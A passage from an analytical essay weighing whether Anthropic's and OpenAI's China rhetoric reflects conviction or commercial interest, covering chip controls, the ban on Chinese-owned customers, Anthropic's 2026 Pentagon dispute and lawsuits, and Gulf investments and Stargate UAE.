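Chip controls would raise costs for Anthropic's cheapest competitors. DeepSeek and Moonshot give their models away or charge far less than Anthropic, and with fewer chips they would struggle to train new models or serve many customers. Factories can also make only a limited number of advanced chips, so a ban on sales to China leaves more for American buyers, including Anthropic, one of the largest.

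Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic had almost never lost a business customer to a Chinese model. If so, it had little to gain at the time from weakening Chinese labs, though a chief executive has good reason to say this in front of investors. The threat was also growing. In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Amodei denied that he wanted to ban open-weight models. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Amodei rejects open model ban, calls for testing* that he called instead for policies to slow China's AI development and for compulsory safety tests on all models, open or closed. Like the American rules Anthropic favours, such tests would burden its competitors more than Anthropic. But Amodei had asked for compulsory tests in 2023, long before Kimi existed, so he did not invent the idea to counter it.

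Distillation matters to Anthropic more directly. In February 2026 the company accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By its count, MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million and DeepSeek for 150,000, or less than 1%. Anthropic holds the logs, so outsiders cannot easily check the figures. OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints, but they have the same interest in doing so. Admissions from the Chinese side are better evidence. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that saves Chinese labs from building their own supply of training data, and an article in a state-owned outlet that described it as a "back door" the labs rely on.

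Amodei had been slow to make this accusation. In January 2025, when many people said DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models, he declined to take a position. Someone who wanted any argument against a competitor would probably have used that one. By May 2026 Anthropic was describing distillation as "systematic industrial espionage" and wanted Congress to make clear that such attacks are illegal. Depending on its wording, such a law could also protect Anthropic from American start-ups that train on Claude's answers.

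The company's third request in May, for Washington to promote exports of American AI, used the administration's own language and would bring in revenue by helping the company find customers abroad. The request is also in tension with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which Amodei rejected the market-share version of the race claim because he thinks AI is closer to nuclear weapons in importance. The two positions are compatible, since the May paper ranks the quality of models above market share, but an export drive is not the first thing one would expect from someone who compares AI to nuclear weapons.

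### The ban on Chinese-owned customers

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms based in China or another restricted country. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, explained the reasons to a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He said Chinese companies had been getting access to American models through subsidiaries abroad, while Chinese law could still compel them to share data with the army and intelligence services. He also said that American AI should not help Chinese platforms win customers around the world. Those platforms include Anthropic's competitors, such as ByteDance, whose coding tool Trae ran partly on Claude and competed with Claude Code.

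When Anthropic announced the ban, one of its executives told the *Financial Times* that it would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". In February 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had given up "several hundred million dollars", which sounds like a larger amount. Neither figure came with a breakdown or a stated time period. Chhabra gave no figure to the Senate. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked either number, and doing so would be difficult because it requires knowing who ultimately owned each customer and how much each customer would have spent.

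If the loss was $250 million a year, it was about 5% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at roughly $5 billion a year in the summer of 2025. That is a serious sacrifice for a growing company. By the third quarter of 2026, revenue was running at about $67 billion a year. If Chinese-owned customers had kept the same 5% share, they would now bring in more than $3 billion a year.

The true cost was probably much lower. Anthropic was short of computing power in 2025 and had just introduced weekly limits for its heaviest users, so it could sell much of the freed capacity to other customers. It had also raised $13 billion from investors in the week it announced the ban, so it was not short of money. Some of the lost customers may have been distilling its models, in which case Anthropic was better off without them, and some will have regained access despite the ban.

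Chhabra told the senators that the company had put national security ahead of its "near-term profit interest". "Near-term" is a fair qualification, because the ban made Anthropic look more trustworthy to the American government, which it wanted as a customer, and so could pay for itself later. Chhabra also asked Congress and the administration to consider similar limits for every American lab. Someone who sincerely feared Chinese access would ask for this because a ban by one company only sends customers to OpenAI or Google, but so would an opportunist who wanted competitors to lose the same revenue.

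### Quarrels with Nvidia and the White House

Nvidia supplies some of the chips Anthropic depends on and wants to sell more chips to China. When Anthropic wrote in 2025 that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and alongside live lobsters, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said soon afterwards that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said.

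Nvidia and Anthropic did business despite their quarrel. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy large amounts of computing power running on Nvidia's chips. Two months later Amodei made his North Korea comparison, which likened his new investor's business plan to arming a dictator. This was risky, but he had good reason to think that Nvidia would tolerate it. Nvidia had agreed to invest after months of the same criticism, and it would risk losing a big customer if it retaliated, because Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon.

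The Trump administration was potentially a more dangerous opponent. On 2 December 2025 Chhabra urged it not to let Nvidia sell H200-class chips to China, and six days later Trump said he would allow it. Amodei was therefore attacking the president's own decision when he spoke at Davos. Trump's adviser David Sacks had already accused Anthropic in October of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks was not a neutral critic, because he was a venture capitalist with many AI investments and favoured wider chip sales. His accusation was mainly about Anthropic's support for state AI laws rather than its views on China.

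Most of Anthropic's political trouble also has causes other than its position on China. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic suspended access for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. The technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that investors should have expected the government to step in when companies build something powerful enough to scare people. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company itself blames its safety positions for the risk of "disproportionate regulatory action". The dispute with the Pentagon was about military uses of Claude. These disputes may show that Amodei has convictions about safety, but they don't show that his position on China has hurt the company.

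Anthropic often agreed with the administration on China. Its May paper praised officials for championing export controls and for the White House's memo on distillation attacks. An opportunistic company with opponents in Washington might well emphasize the one subject on which it could find allies there.

Journalists and campaigners without a stake in chip sales have objected for other reasons. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up the DeepSeek essay as a plea to live under all-powerful American AI rather than the Chinese equivalent. Amodei wrote in that essay that he wanted to prevent military dominance, not to deny anyone the benefits of AI in science and medicine. But military and medical AI run on the same chips, so a policy that keeps them from China's military also deprives its hospitals.

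Anthropic has also lost at least one researcher partly because of the campaign. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who had worked on Claude, left for Google DeepMind in 2025 and attributed about 40% of his decision to what he called the company's anti-China statements. AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, and many of the best come from China, so a position that drives some of them away could eventually hurt Anthropic more than losing the customers.

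### What Anthropic told investors about China

Exaggeration is riskier in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, than in a Senate hearing or an essay. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in a prospectus without proving that it meant to deceive them. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company can be liable even for an opinion it did not sincerely hold, a risk that few other documents in this debate carry.

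*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the China-related risks disclosed to investors in the prospectus. Tighter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated countries move faster. Washington could further restrict whom Anthropic may serve, and a conflict over Taiwan could disrupt chip supplies for years. Competitors could use distillation to offer cheaper products without Claude's safety controls.

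The prospectus treats China much more as a business risk than as part of the contest between democracy and tyranny that Amodei describes in his essays, but the difference has an innocent explanation. Companies are liable for omitting serious risks as well as for making false statements, so their lawyers list everything that could go wrong. A long list of dangers from China is therefore weak evidence of how worried Amodei is. The prospectus also warns that regulation could help foreign competitors, which is consistent with Anthropic's campaign for regulation. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that strict rules would have serious drawbacks without controls on the supply chain.

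The factual statements in the prospectus are more useful. Anthropic repeated there that it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations in September 2025, and said that only a small number of the attacks succeeded. The company's public report in November had also mentioned the low success rate, but Chhabra left it out of his written testimony to the Senate, where he described the campaign as proof that the danger was no longer speculative. Because a prospectus has legal consequences, repeating the accusation there makes it more credible that Anthropic believes it. Zhou still regards the accusation as one-sided, and the company has not published enough evidence for outsiders to confirm who was responsible.

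Anthropic also admitted that its export compliance had not always been effective, that it had reported some violations to the authorities, and that outsiders had gotten around its controls. If banned customers can still buy access, the ban loses Anthropic less money than it expected.

The prospectus is weaker evidence about Anthropic's other convictions. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in a close reading titled *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the document nonetheless played down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to make Anthropic sound like a normal business. If the company softened its fears about AI for investors, it may have done the same with its fears about China.

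### Whether the costs are large enough

Anthropic loses almost nothing by calling for chip controls. Its quarrel with Nvidia was riskier, although Nvidia later invested in the company. Amodei's criticism of the H200 decision was also risky, because it could have brought retaliation from a president who rarely ignores criticism. Nvidia's investment does not make Amodei's earlier remarks worthless as evidence of conviction, since what matters is the risk he could see at the time. But neither the quarrel nor the criticism required him to give up anything definite.

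Even if Anthropic replaced most of the revenue it lost through the customer ban, it gave up a growing group of customers that OpenAI and Google could still serve, before any law required it to. Many executives in Dario Amodei's position would have waited for the law. Suppose that a believer would have imposed the ban with probability 0.5 and an opportunist with probability 0.2. These numbers are invented, but the 0.2 allows for the fact that an opportunist would also want goodwill in Washington and protection against distillation. The ratio of 2.5 would move an undecided observer from even odds to about 71% in favour of a believer. If the ban cost Anthropic almost nothing, the ratio would fall towards 1, so this estimate depends on the revenue figure, which is unchecked.

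The ban is therefore moderate evidence that Amodei believes what he says about China, but weaker evidence of why he believes it, because someone whose sincere belief was shaped by commercial interest would have imposed it just as readily. Anthropic could easily strengthen the evidence by letting an auditor publish how much the excluded customers had been spending before September 2025.

The ban would be a better test of Anthropic's conviction if it began to hurt the company financially. That could happen if computing power became plentiful, growth slowed and Chinese-owned firms abroad offered billions of dollars a year. Anthropic's founders hold a special share with just over half the votes on most matters, so new shareholders could not easily force Amodei to lift the ban. He would be free to refuse the money, and could not blame investors if he accepted it.

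## Defence contracts and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic did something the American government wanted when it turned away Chinese-owned customers. But in February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. A company that talked about defending democracy only to win contracts would probably have agreed.

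### How the labs came to work for the military

OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase without announcing it but kept a narrower rule against developing weapons or harming people. Two days later, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported the change. OpenAI's spokesman, Niko Felix, first said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. He later added that it was planning cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and wanted a policy that allowed such discussions. Neither explanation mentioned China. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, pointed out that the narrower rule could open a lucrative defence market.

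The China argument came later, in December 2024, when OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril announced that they would work together on defences against drones and cited an accelerating race with China. OpenAI had not mentioned China when it made the January change, but this is only weak evidence that it had other reasons, because it was trying not to draw attention to the change at all.

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon project that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. Google introduced its new principles in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, which justified them by citing a "global competition" for leadership in AI and saying that "democracies should lead in AI development". The post named no competitor and did not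 mention that Google had dropped the promises.

The post appeared two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, so worry about China could explain the timing, but so could the arrival of a new administration that wanted more AI in the armed forces. Google already shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with three competitors. Demis Hassabis, who co-wrote the post, had reportedly insisted when he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 that its technology stay out of military work, even though this might have lost him the sale. The post's few lines about democracies do little to explain such a large change of mind.

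Anthropic also moved early. In June 2024 it began to make exceptions to its usage rules for selected government agencies, and that November it agreed to supply Claude to defence and intelligence agencies with Palantir and Amazon. Amodei had published his essay on an "entente" of democracies a month before. Someone who believed the essay's argument would naturally have helped the military, but the essay was also a good way for Anthropic to introduce itself to a new customer.

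### What the contracts were worth

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI's award had become public a month earlier. A ceiling is the most the government may spend, and the guaranteed sum can be far smaller. The Pentagon committed only $1.9 million to OpenAI at the start, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*.

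OpenAI's revenue was then running at $10 billion a year, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal* (2025), so it earned $1.9 million about every 100 minutes. The full $200 million, for about a year of work, would have been 2% of its yearly revenue. The same award was worth about 4% of Anthropic's yearly revenue and less than 0.1% of Google's. It could have made a large difference only to xAI, which was earning much less than the others.

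These sums are too small to explain years of talk about China, but the companies were surely thinking about later contracts. The Pentagon can follow a successful prototype with a much larger order without a new competition. Anonymous insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that a lasting blacklisting would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts in coming years. Anthropic's own forecast was far lower. AllMind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions* reports that the company had expected more than $500 million in recurring public-sector revenue for 2026, less than 3% of its annualised revenue as of March. The labs had much more to gain from lighter regulation and government help with data centres than from selling software to the armed forces.

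### Two conditions and an ultimatum

The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, traces the dispute to January 2026, when American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir whether American forces had used Anthropic's AI in the raid. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael said on a podcast that the department's dependence on Anthropic came as a shock. Amodei says that Anthropic has never objected to any particular military operation. Both accounts could be true, since a company can ask about an operation without objecting to it, but a military customer might well take the question as an objection.

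The Pentagon then demanded that Anthropic accept "any lawful use" of Claude. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February and threatened to use government powers to take the technology, or to shut the company out of defence work, if Anthropic refused. The first threat relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and the second on designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company. He called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated Anthropic as a danger to it.

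Amodei refused the day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, he began with his belief in using AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries". He listed what Anthropic had done against China, including its ban on Chinese-owned customers, and only then explained his two conditions.

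He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but powerful AI could combine them into a complete picture of the life of every person in the population. A promise to obey the law would therefore not prevent the surveillance he feared.

His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He accepted that weapons which choose and attack targets without human involvement "may prove critical for our national defense", but said that today's models were too unreliable to control them. The Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help with research to make them more reliable. This position is compatible with expecting to need such weapons against China.

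The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the restrictions would not have prevented anything the military wanted to do. But the Pentagon also had a principle to defend, since voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not the head of a software company. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the last offer contained "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

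After the talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation and said that every military contractor would have to cut all commercial ties with the company. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, pointed out that this would force Nvidia, Amazon and Google to sell their stakes in Anthropic. He called it "attempted corporate murder", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business*. Anthropic answered that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. The formal letter arrived on 4 March, and Amodei read it as covering only the use of Claude within military contracts.

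### OpenAI's agreement on the same night

Altman had told his staff that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). He also said he still wanted a deal, and within hours of Trump's order he got one that let the military use OpenAI's models on classified networks.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI gave two reasons for the contract. It said the armed forces needed strong models because of "growing threats from potential adversaries", and that it wanted to calm relations between the government and the labs. The contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had rejected. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control.

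OpenAI relied more on technical safeguards. Its models would run only in the cloud, so nobody could install one on a drone, and it would monitor military use through its own filters and security-cleared staff. It also said the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limits. Amodei doubted the safeguards because a model cannot detect whether a human is supervising a weapon or whether the data it is analysing comes from Americans. He also noted that Hegseth could change the policy on human control by himself. OpenAI's reading of the contract would answer that last objection if a court accepted it.

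Users and employees protested, and Altman conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Lawyers pointed out that words like "deliberate" still allow the government to collect Americans' data incidentally while pursuing someone else.

The agreement is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believe about China. Because the military was losing Claude, both someone who feared China and someone who wanted the business would have wanted it to have another good model quickly. OpenAI also asked the government to offer the same terms to every lab and to drop the designation of Anthropic. That was generous to a competitor, but OpenAI also had reason to fear a precedent that the government could later use against it.

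### Amodei's memo and his apology

By his own account, Amodei wrote a memo to his staff within hours of the announcements on 27 February. It went to more than 2,000 people, and The Information published it on 4 March. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* quotes it at length. Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because "we haven't donated to Trump", whereas Brockman had, and because the company had not offered "dictator-style praise". He also mentioned its support for regulation and its refusal to give up its red lines. He estimated that safeguards like OpenAI's were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater".

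Amodei also describes a late offer in the memo. The Pentagon would have agreed to his company's terms in return for cutting a single phrase, about "analysis of bulk acquired data". The phrase addressed a danger he had described in public a day earlier, when he wrote about agencies buying people's records. He gave his staff the same reason on surveillance that he gave the public, but in more detail. Three days after the talks failed, the Pentagon accepted a clause from OpenAI about purchased data. Either it had become more flexible, or it preferred OpenAI's looser wording, or, as Amodei believed, it objected to Anthropic itself.

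He was much less consistent about the government. In public he stressed how much Anthropic and the Pentagon had in common, but he told his staff that the administration was punishing Anthropic for a lack of political loyalty. China was also more prominent in his public statement, and is absent from the passages of the memo that The Decoder quotes. He had little reason to raise it there, because his staff already knew his views on China and he was writing about OpenAI. Still, the contrast suggests he began the public statement with autocratic adversaries partly to convince officials that Anthropic was on their side.

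Amodei must have known that a message to 2,000 people could leak, but it is still good evidence, because nobody trying to please the government would have written it. Semafor reported that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute until the leak infuriated officials, who then pressed ahead with the designation.

The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei apologised for the memo's tone and said that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He withdrew none of its specific claims. He was under great pressure by then. Investors wanted a settlement, and one person briefed on the matter had complained to Reuters of "an ego and diplomacy problem". Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* portrayed him as grovelling. The apology is therefore poor evidence that he had changed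 his mind. Its friendliest line, about having more in common with the department than differences, nearly repeated what he had said at a Morgan Stanley event before the memo leaked.

### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in March 2026. The government had used two laws to exclude the company, so the dispute went to two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August a federal court in California held that one designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That ruling supports the memo's claim that the government was punishing the company.

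On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude posed a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

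Neither court had to decide whether Amodei was sincere. Anthropic's decision to sue is weak evidence that he was, because any company would fight a label that might drive away its customers.

### Whether an opportunist would have refused

Sceptics can point out that Anthropic gave up little revenue and gained much admiration. Claude rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps. In the memo, Amodei told staff that the public "see us as the heroes" and mentioned the ranking, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal*. Many of his employees had joined because of the company's principles, and rivals would gladly have hired them if he had given in.

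But Amodei had to decide before he knew how the public would react, and he was risking more than the contracts. Suppose he expected to lose all $500 million in public-sector revenue. He also saw a one-in-ten chance that Hegseth would scare off enough contractors and investors to cost Anthropic a third of its total revenue, which was running at about $19 billion a year by early March. That chance adds about $630 million to the expected loss, for a total of $1.1 billion. About 80% of the company's revenue came from businesses. The rest, about $3.8 billion, would have had to grow by about 30% to offset that loss. The one-in-ten chance and the one-third loss are invented, but an opportunist would have needed great confidence in the public's sympathy to take that risk.

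Anthropic's court filings suggest that the danger was real. One customer paused a $15 million deal, and two financial firms would not sign contracts worth a combined $80 million unless they could cancel at will. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", as quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic had to show serious harm to win in court, so Rao had reason to emphasise the worst case. But the company's revenue more than tripled by the autumn, even though the Pentagon said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers.

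Frontier Voices' *Geopolitics* notes that in the same month, under competitive pressure, Anthropic dropped a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself. Amodei gave way to competitors but not to the Pentagon, which suggests that he feels more strongly about surveillance than about that pledge, or that he thought breaking the pledge would lose him less support among staff and customers.

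The refusal is stronger evidence of conviction than the ban on Chinese-owned customers, because the government had threatened to punish the company for refusing. But the conviction of Anthropic's chief executive was about surveillance and unreliable weapons, and he could have refused on the same grounds without ever having thought about China. Fearing China above all might have made it harder to refuse, because Claude was already helping the military plan operations and analyse intelligence.

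Amodei never had to choose between his conditions and America's strength, because he offered the Pentagon his models at nominal cost until it had replaced them, and OpenAI, Google and xAI were ready to step in. But insiders told Axios that competitors might need months to match Claude in warfare, which should have worried anyone who thinks a lead of a few months could settle the contest with China. Amodei could answer that unreliable weapons would not make America stronger, but that applies to only one of his conditions.

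### Loyalty to Washington and belief in a bloc of democracies

Most of what the labs say about China is consistent with believing either that the United States must win because it is their country or that democracies must win because autocrats would use AI to control their people. A chief executive with either belief would support chip controls and sell models to the Pentagon, so these acts cannot show which belief he holds.

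The two beliefs conflict when an elected American government asks for something that looks autocratic. A nationalist has no special reason to refuse, since surveillance at home does not weaken America against China. Someone who fears AI in the hands of autocrats does have a reason to refuse, because he would be helping to build at home what he says he wants to prevent abroad. Amodei refused, and said that mass domestic surveillance was "incompatible with democratic values". His refusal is more consistent with the argument in his essays than with loyalty to whoever governs in Washington.

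OpenAI also appealed to democratic principles, so it would be unfair to conclude that it cares less about democracy than Anthropic. It said that the only good path was "deep collaboration between AI efforts and the democratic process", and Altman said in March that it was bad for society when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power. On this view, a company respects democracy by leaving decisions about war to elected officials. Amodei defended limits on what even an elected government may do. Both ideas have long histories in democratic thought, though Altman's position also won OpenAI the contract.

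Anthropic's conditions are also narrower than a belief in a bloc of democracies would suggest. The company objects to mass surveillance of Americans but supports lawful foreign intelligence work. An American agency could buy the phone records of millions of Germans and analyse them with Claude without breaking Anthropic's rule on domestic surveillance, even though Germany is the kind of country that Amodei's entente would need.

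## Gulf money and Gulf data centres

American labs that warn about Chinese autocracy also do business with autocrats in the Gulf. Funds that answer to the rulers of Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia own shares in frontier labs, and OpenAI is a partner in a huge data centre just outside Abu Dhabi. These deals help to distinguish conviction from commercial interest, which usually lead labs to say the same things about China.

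A lab leader who opposes authoritarian AI in any country should treat the Gulf monarchies much like China. He would turn down their money and refuse to put powerful chips where their governments could seize them. A leader who cares only about rivalry with China should want to tie the Gulf to American technology, and should ask its rulers mainly to keep the chips away from Beijing. A leader who follows his commercial interest should accept any legal money.

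Even a consistent opponent of autocracy might fear China more than the United Arab Emirates, which has about 11 million inhabitants, most of them foreign workers, and no lab close to the frontier. But size matters only if the fear is that an autocracy will dominate other countries. The ruler of a small country can still use AI against his own subjects, and the Emirates have a poor record. Political parties are illegal there, and Freedom House gives the country 18 points out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties, as The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) notes, while China gets 9.

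### MGX, G42 and their ties to China

The largest Emirati deals with American labs run through Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser. TBPN Digest (2025) puts the assets under his control at about $1.4 trillion. He chairs G42, the country's leading AI company, and MGX, an investment fund that G42 and the state investor Mubadala launched in 2024. By June 2026 MGX owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

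Altman was already raising money in the Emirates in 2023, the year before his op-ed on democratic and authoritarian AI. MGX joined an OpenAI funding round in October 2024, and in January 2025 it backed Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre venture. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in October 2025 MGX bought existing OpenAI shares at a $500 billion valuation. A year later OpenAI was asking MGX and the asset manager BlackRock for more money, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI wanted $30 billion and had closed the first $11 billion by early November, according to Emarat Al Youm's *«أوبن.إيه.آي» تنجز صفقة تمويل بـ 11 مليار دولار* (2026).

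G42 used to work closely with Chinese companies, buying equipment from Huawei and holding shares in ByteDance. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restrictions on G42. G42 then said that it had sold its Chinese holdings and was removing Chinese hardware, although another Abu Dhabi firm that Tahnoon chairs reportedly took over some of the investments. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 (CSIS, *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*) and took a seat on its board.

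American pressure changed G42's dealings with China, but the argument was much less about surveillance. In 2020 Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked Tahnoon and G42 to ToTok, a messaging app that *The New York Times* had exposed as an Emirati spying tool. An engineer who had worked at G42 later told WIRED that AI analysed every voice, video and text chat on the app for anything the government considered suspicious. A lab that opposed authoritarian AI in any country would have had to ask about ToTok before asking about Huawei.

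### Stargate UAE

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the U.S. and UAE governments unveiled a planned ten-square-mile campus with five gigawatts of data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and American companies would help operate it. The site is within 2,000 miles of nearly half the world's population, so it could serve customers across Asia and Africa.

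OpenAI announced its own part a week later in *Introducing Stargate UAE*, which described a one-gigawatt cluster with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners and the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The Emirates would also invest in Stargate's American sites and become the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". The cluster is to cost about $30 billion. OpenAI gains computing power, a national customer and money for its American data centres, while G42 bears much of the burden of construction.

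The campus needs American export licences for its chips. In May 2025 the governments reached a preliminary agreement that would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips a year. Phenomenal World (2026) describes this as permission for G42 to import that many H100s a year, though according to early reports, G42 would get only a fifth and American companies the rest. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so a full year's allowance would need 700 megawatts, three and a half times what the first stage supplies. The licences that followed were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 of the newer GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company.

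OpenAI stressed that it had developed the project in close coordination with the American government. But Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee describe a reported deal, signed four days before Trump's inauguration, in which Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Although the timing doesn't prove that the purchase influenced the chip licences, the deal makes the government's approval weaker evidence that the project is good for American security.

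Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the first two buildings were complete by 8 December 2026. Their capacity is 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned total. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours and damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates. In April its armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that officials now expect to spread the later phases across the country and may put some underground. G42 says that work is going as planned.

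The Abu Dhabi site lies near an air base that hosts American troops. Yemen's Houthi movement had already fired missiles at the city in 2022, so OpenAI could have foreseen the risk of attack. Someone who thought computing power would decide the contest with China might hesitate to put a gigawatt of it there. OpenAI could reply that it is building most of its capacity in the United States, and that losing this data centre would set it back only a little.

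### What "democratic AI" requires of the Emirati state

Stargate UAE was the first project of OpenAI for Countries, a programme that the company had launched two weeks earlier to spread "democratic AI". The programme's first partner, the United Arab Emirates, is a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI (2025) explained "democratic AI" with examples: people's freedom to choose how they use AI, free competition, and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control".

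The published terms require the Emirates to stop anyone from diverting the technology, to help check who uses the computing power, and to invest in American data centres. According to Reuters, the Emirates also agreed to cut their AI ties with China. None of these terms requires the state to change how it treats its critics or to stop using AI to watch them. OpenAI has also not published any Emirati commitment to the "democratic AI principles" that Lehane had wanted countries to accept in return for unlimited chips.

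OpenAI's security rules for partner countries have the same gap. They would hinder Chinese hackers but do not protect Emirati dissidents. In *Our Approach to Security*, OpenAI promises to approve everyone with access to its models, guard against spies and disloyal staff, and assess the risks of each new model before deploying it abroad.

OpenAI says in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that it will not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance in any country. It also promises that local versions of ChatGPT will not change the substance or balance of the facts, and that it will tell users when the law has forced it to leave something out. Telling users about omissions has some value because they then know there is more to find, whereas a Chinese model may change the subject without saying so.

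OpenAI published those promises on 6 February 2026, the day Albergotti reported that it was building a special version of ChatGPT with G42 for the Emirati government. It would suit the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on it said the Emirates hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI's promises about omitted content apply to products it offers directly to consumers, so they may not cover a version built for officials. The rules against persecution and mass surveillance apply everywhere, but to enforce them OpenAI would have to detect a breach by its own partner and then act against one of its largest investors.

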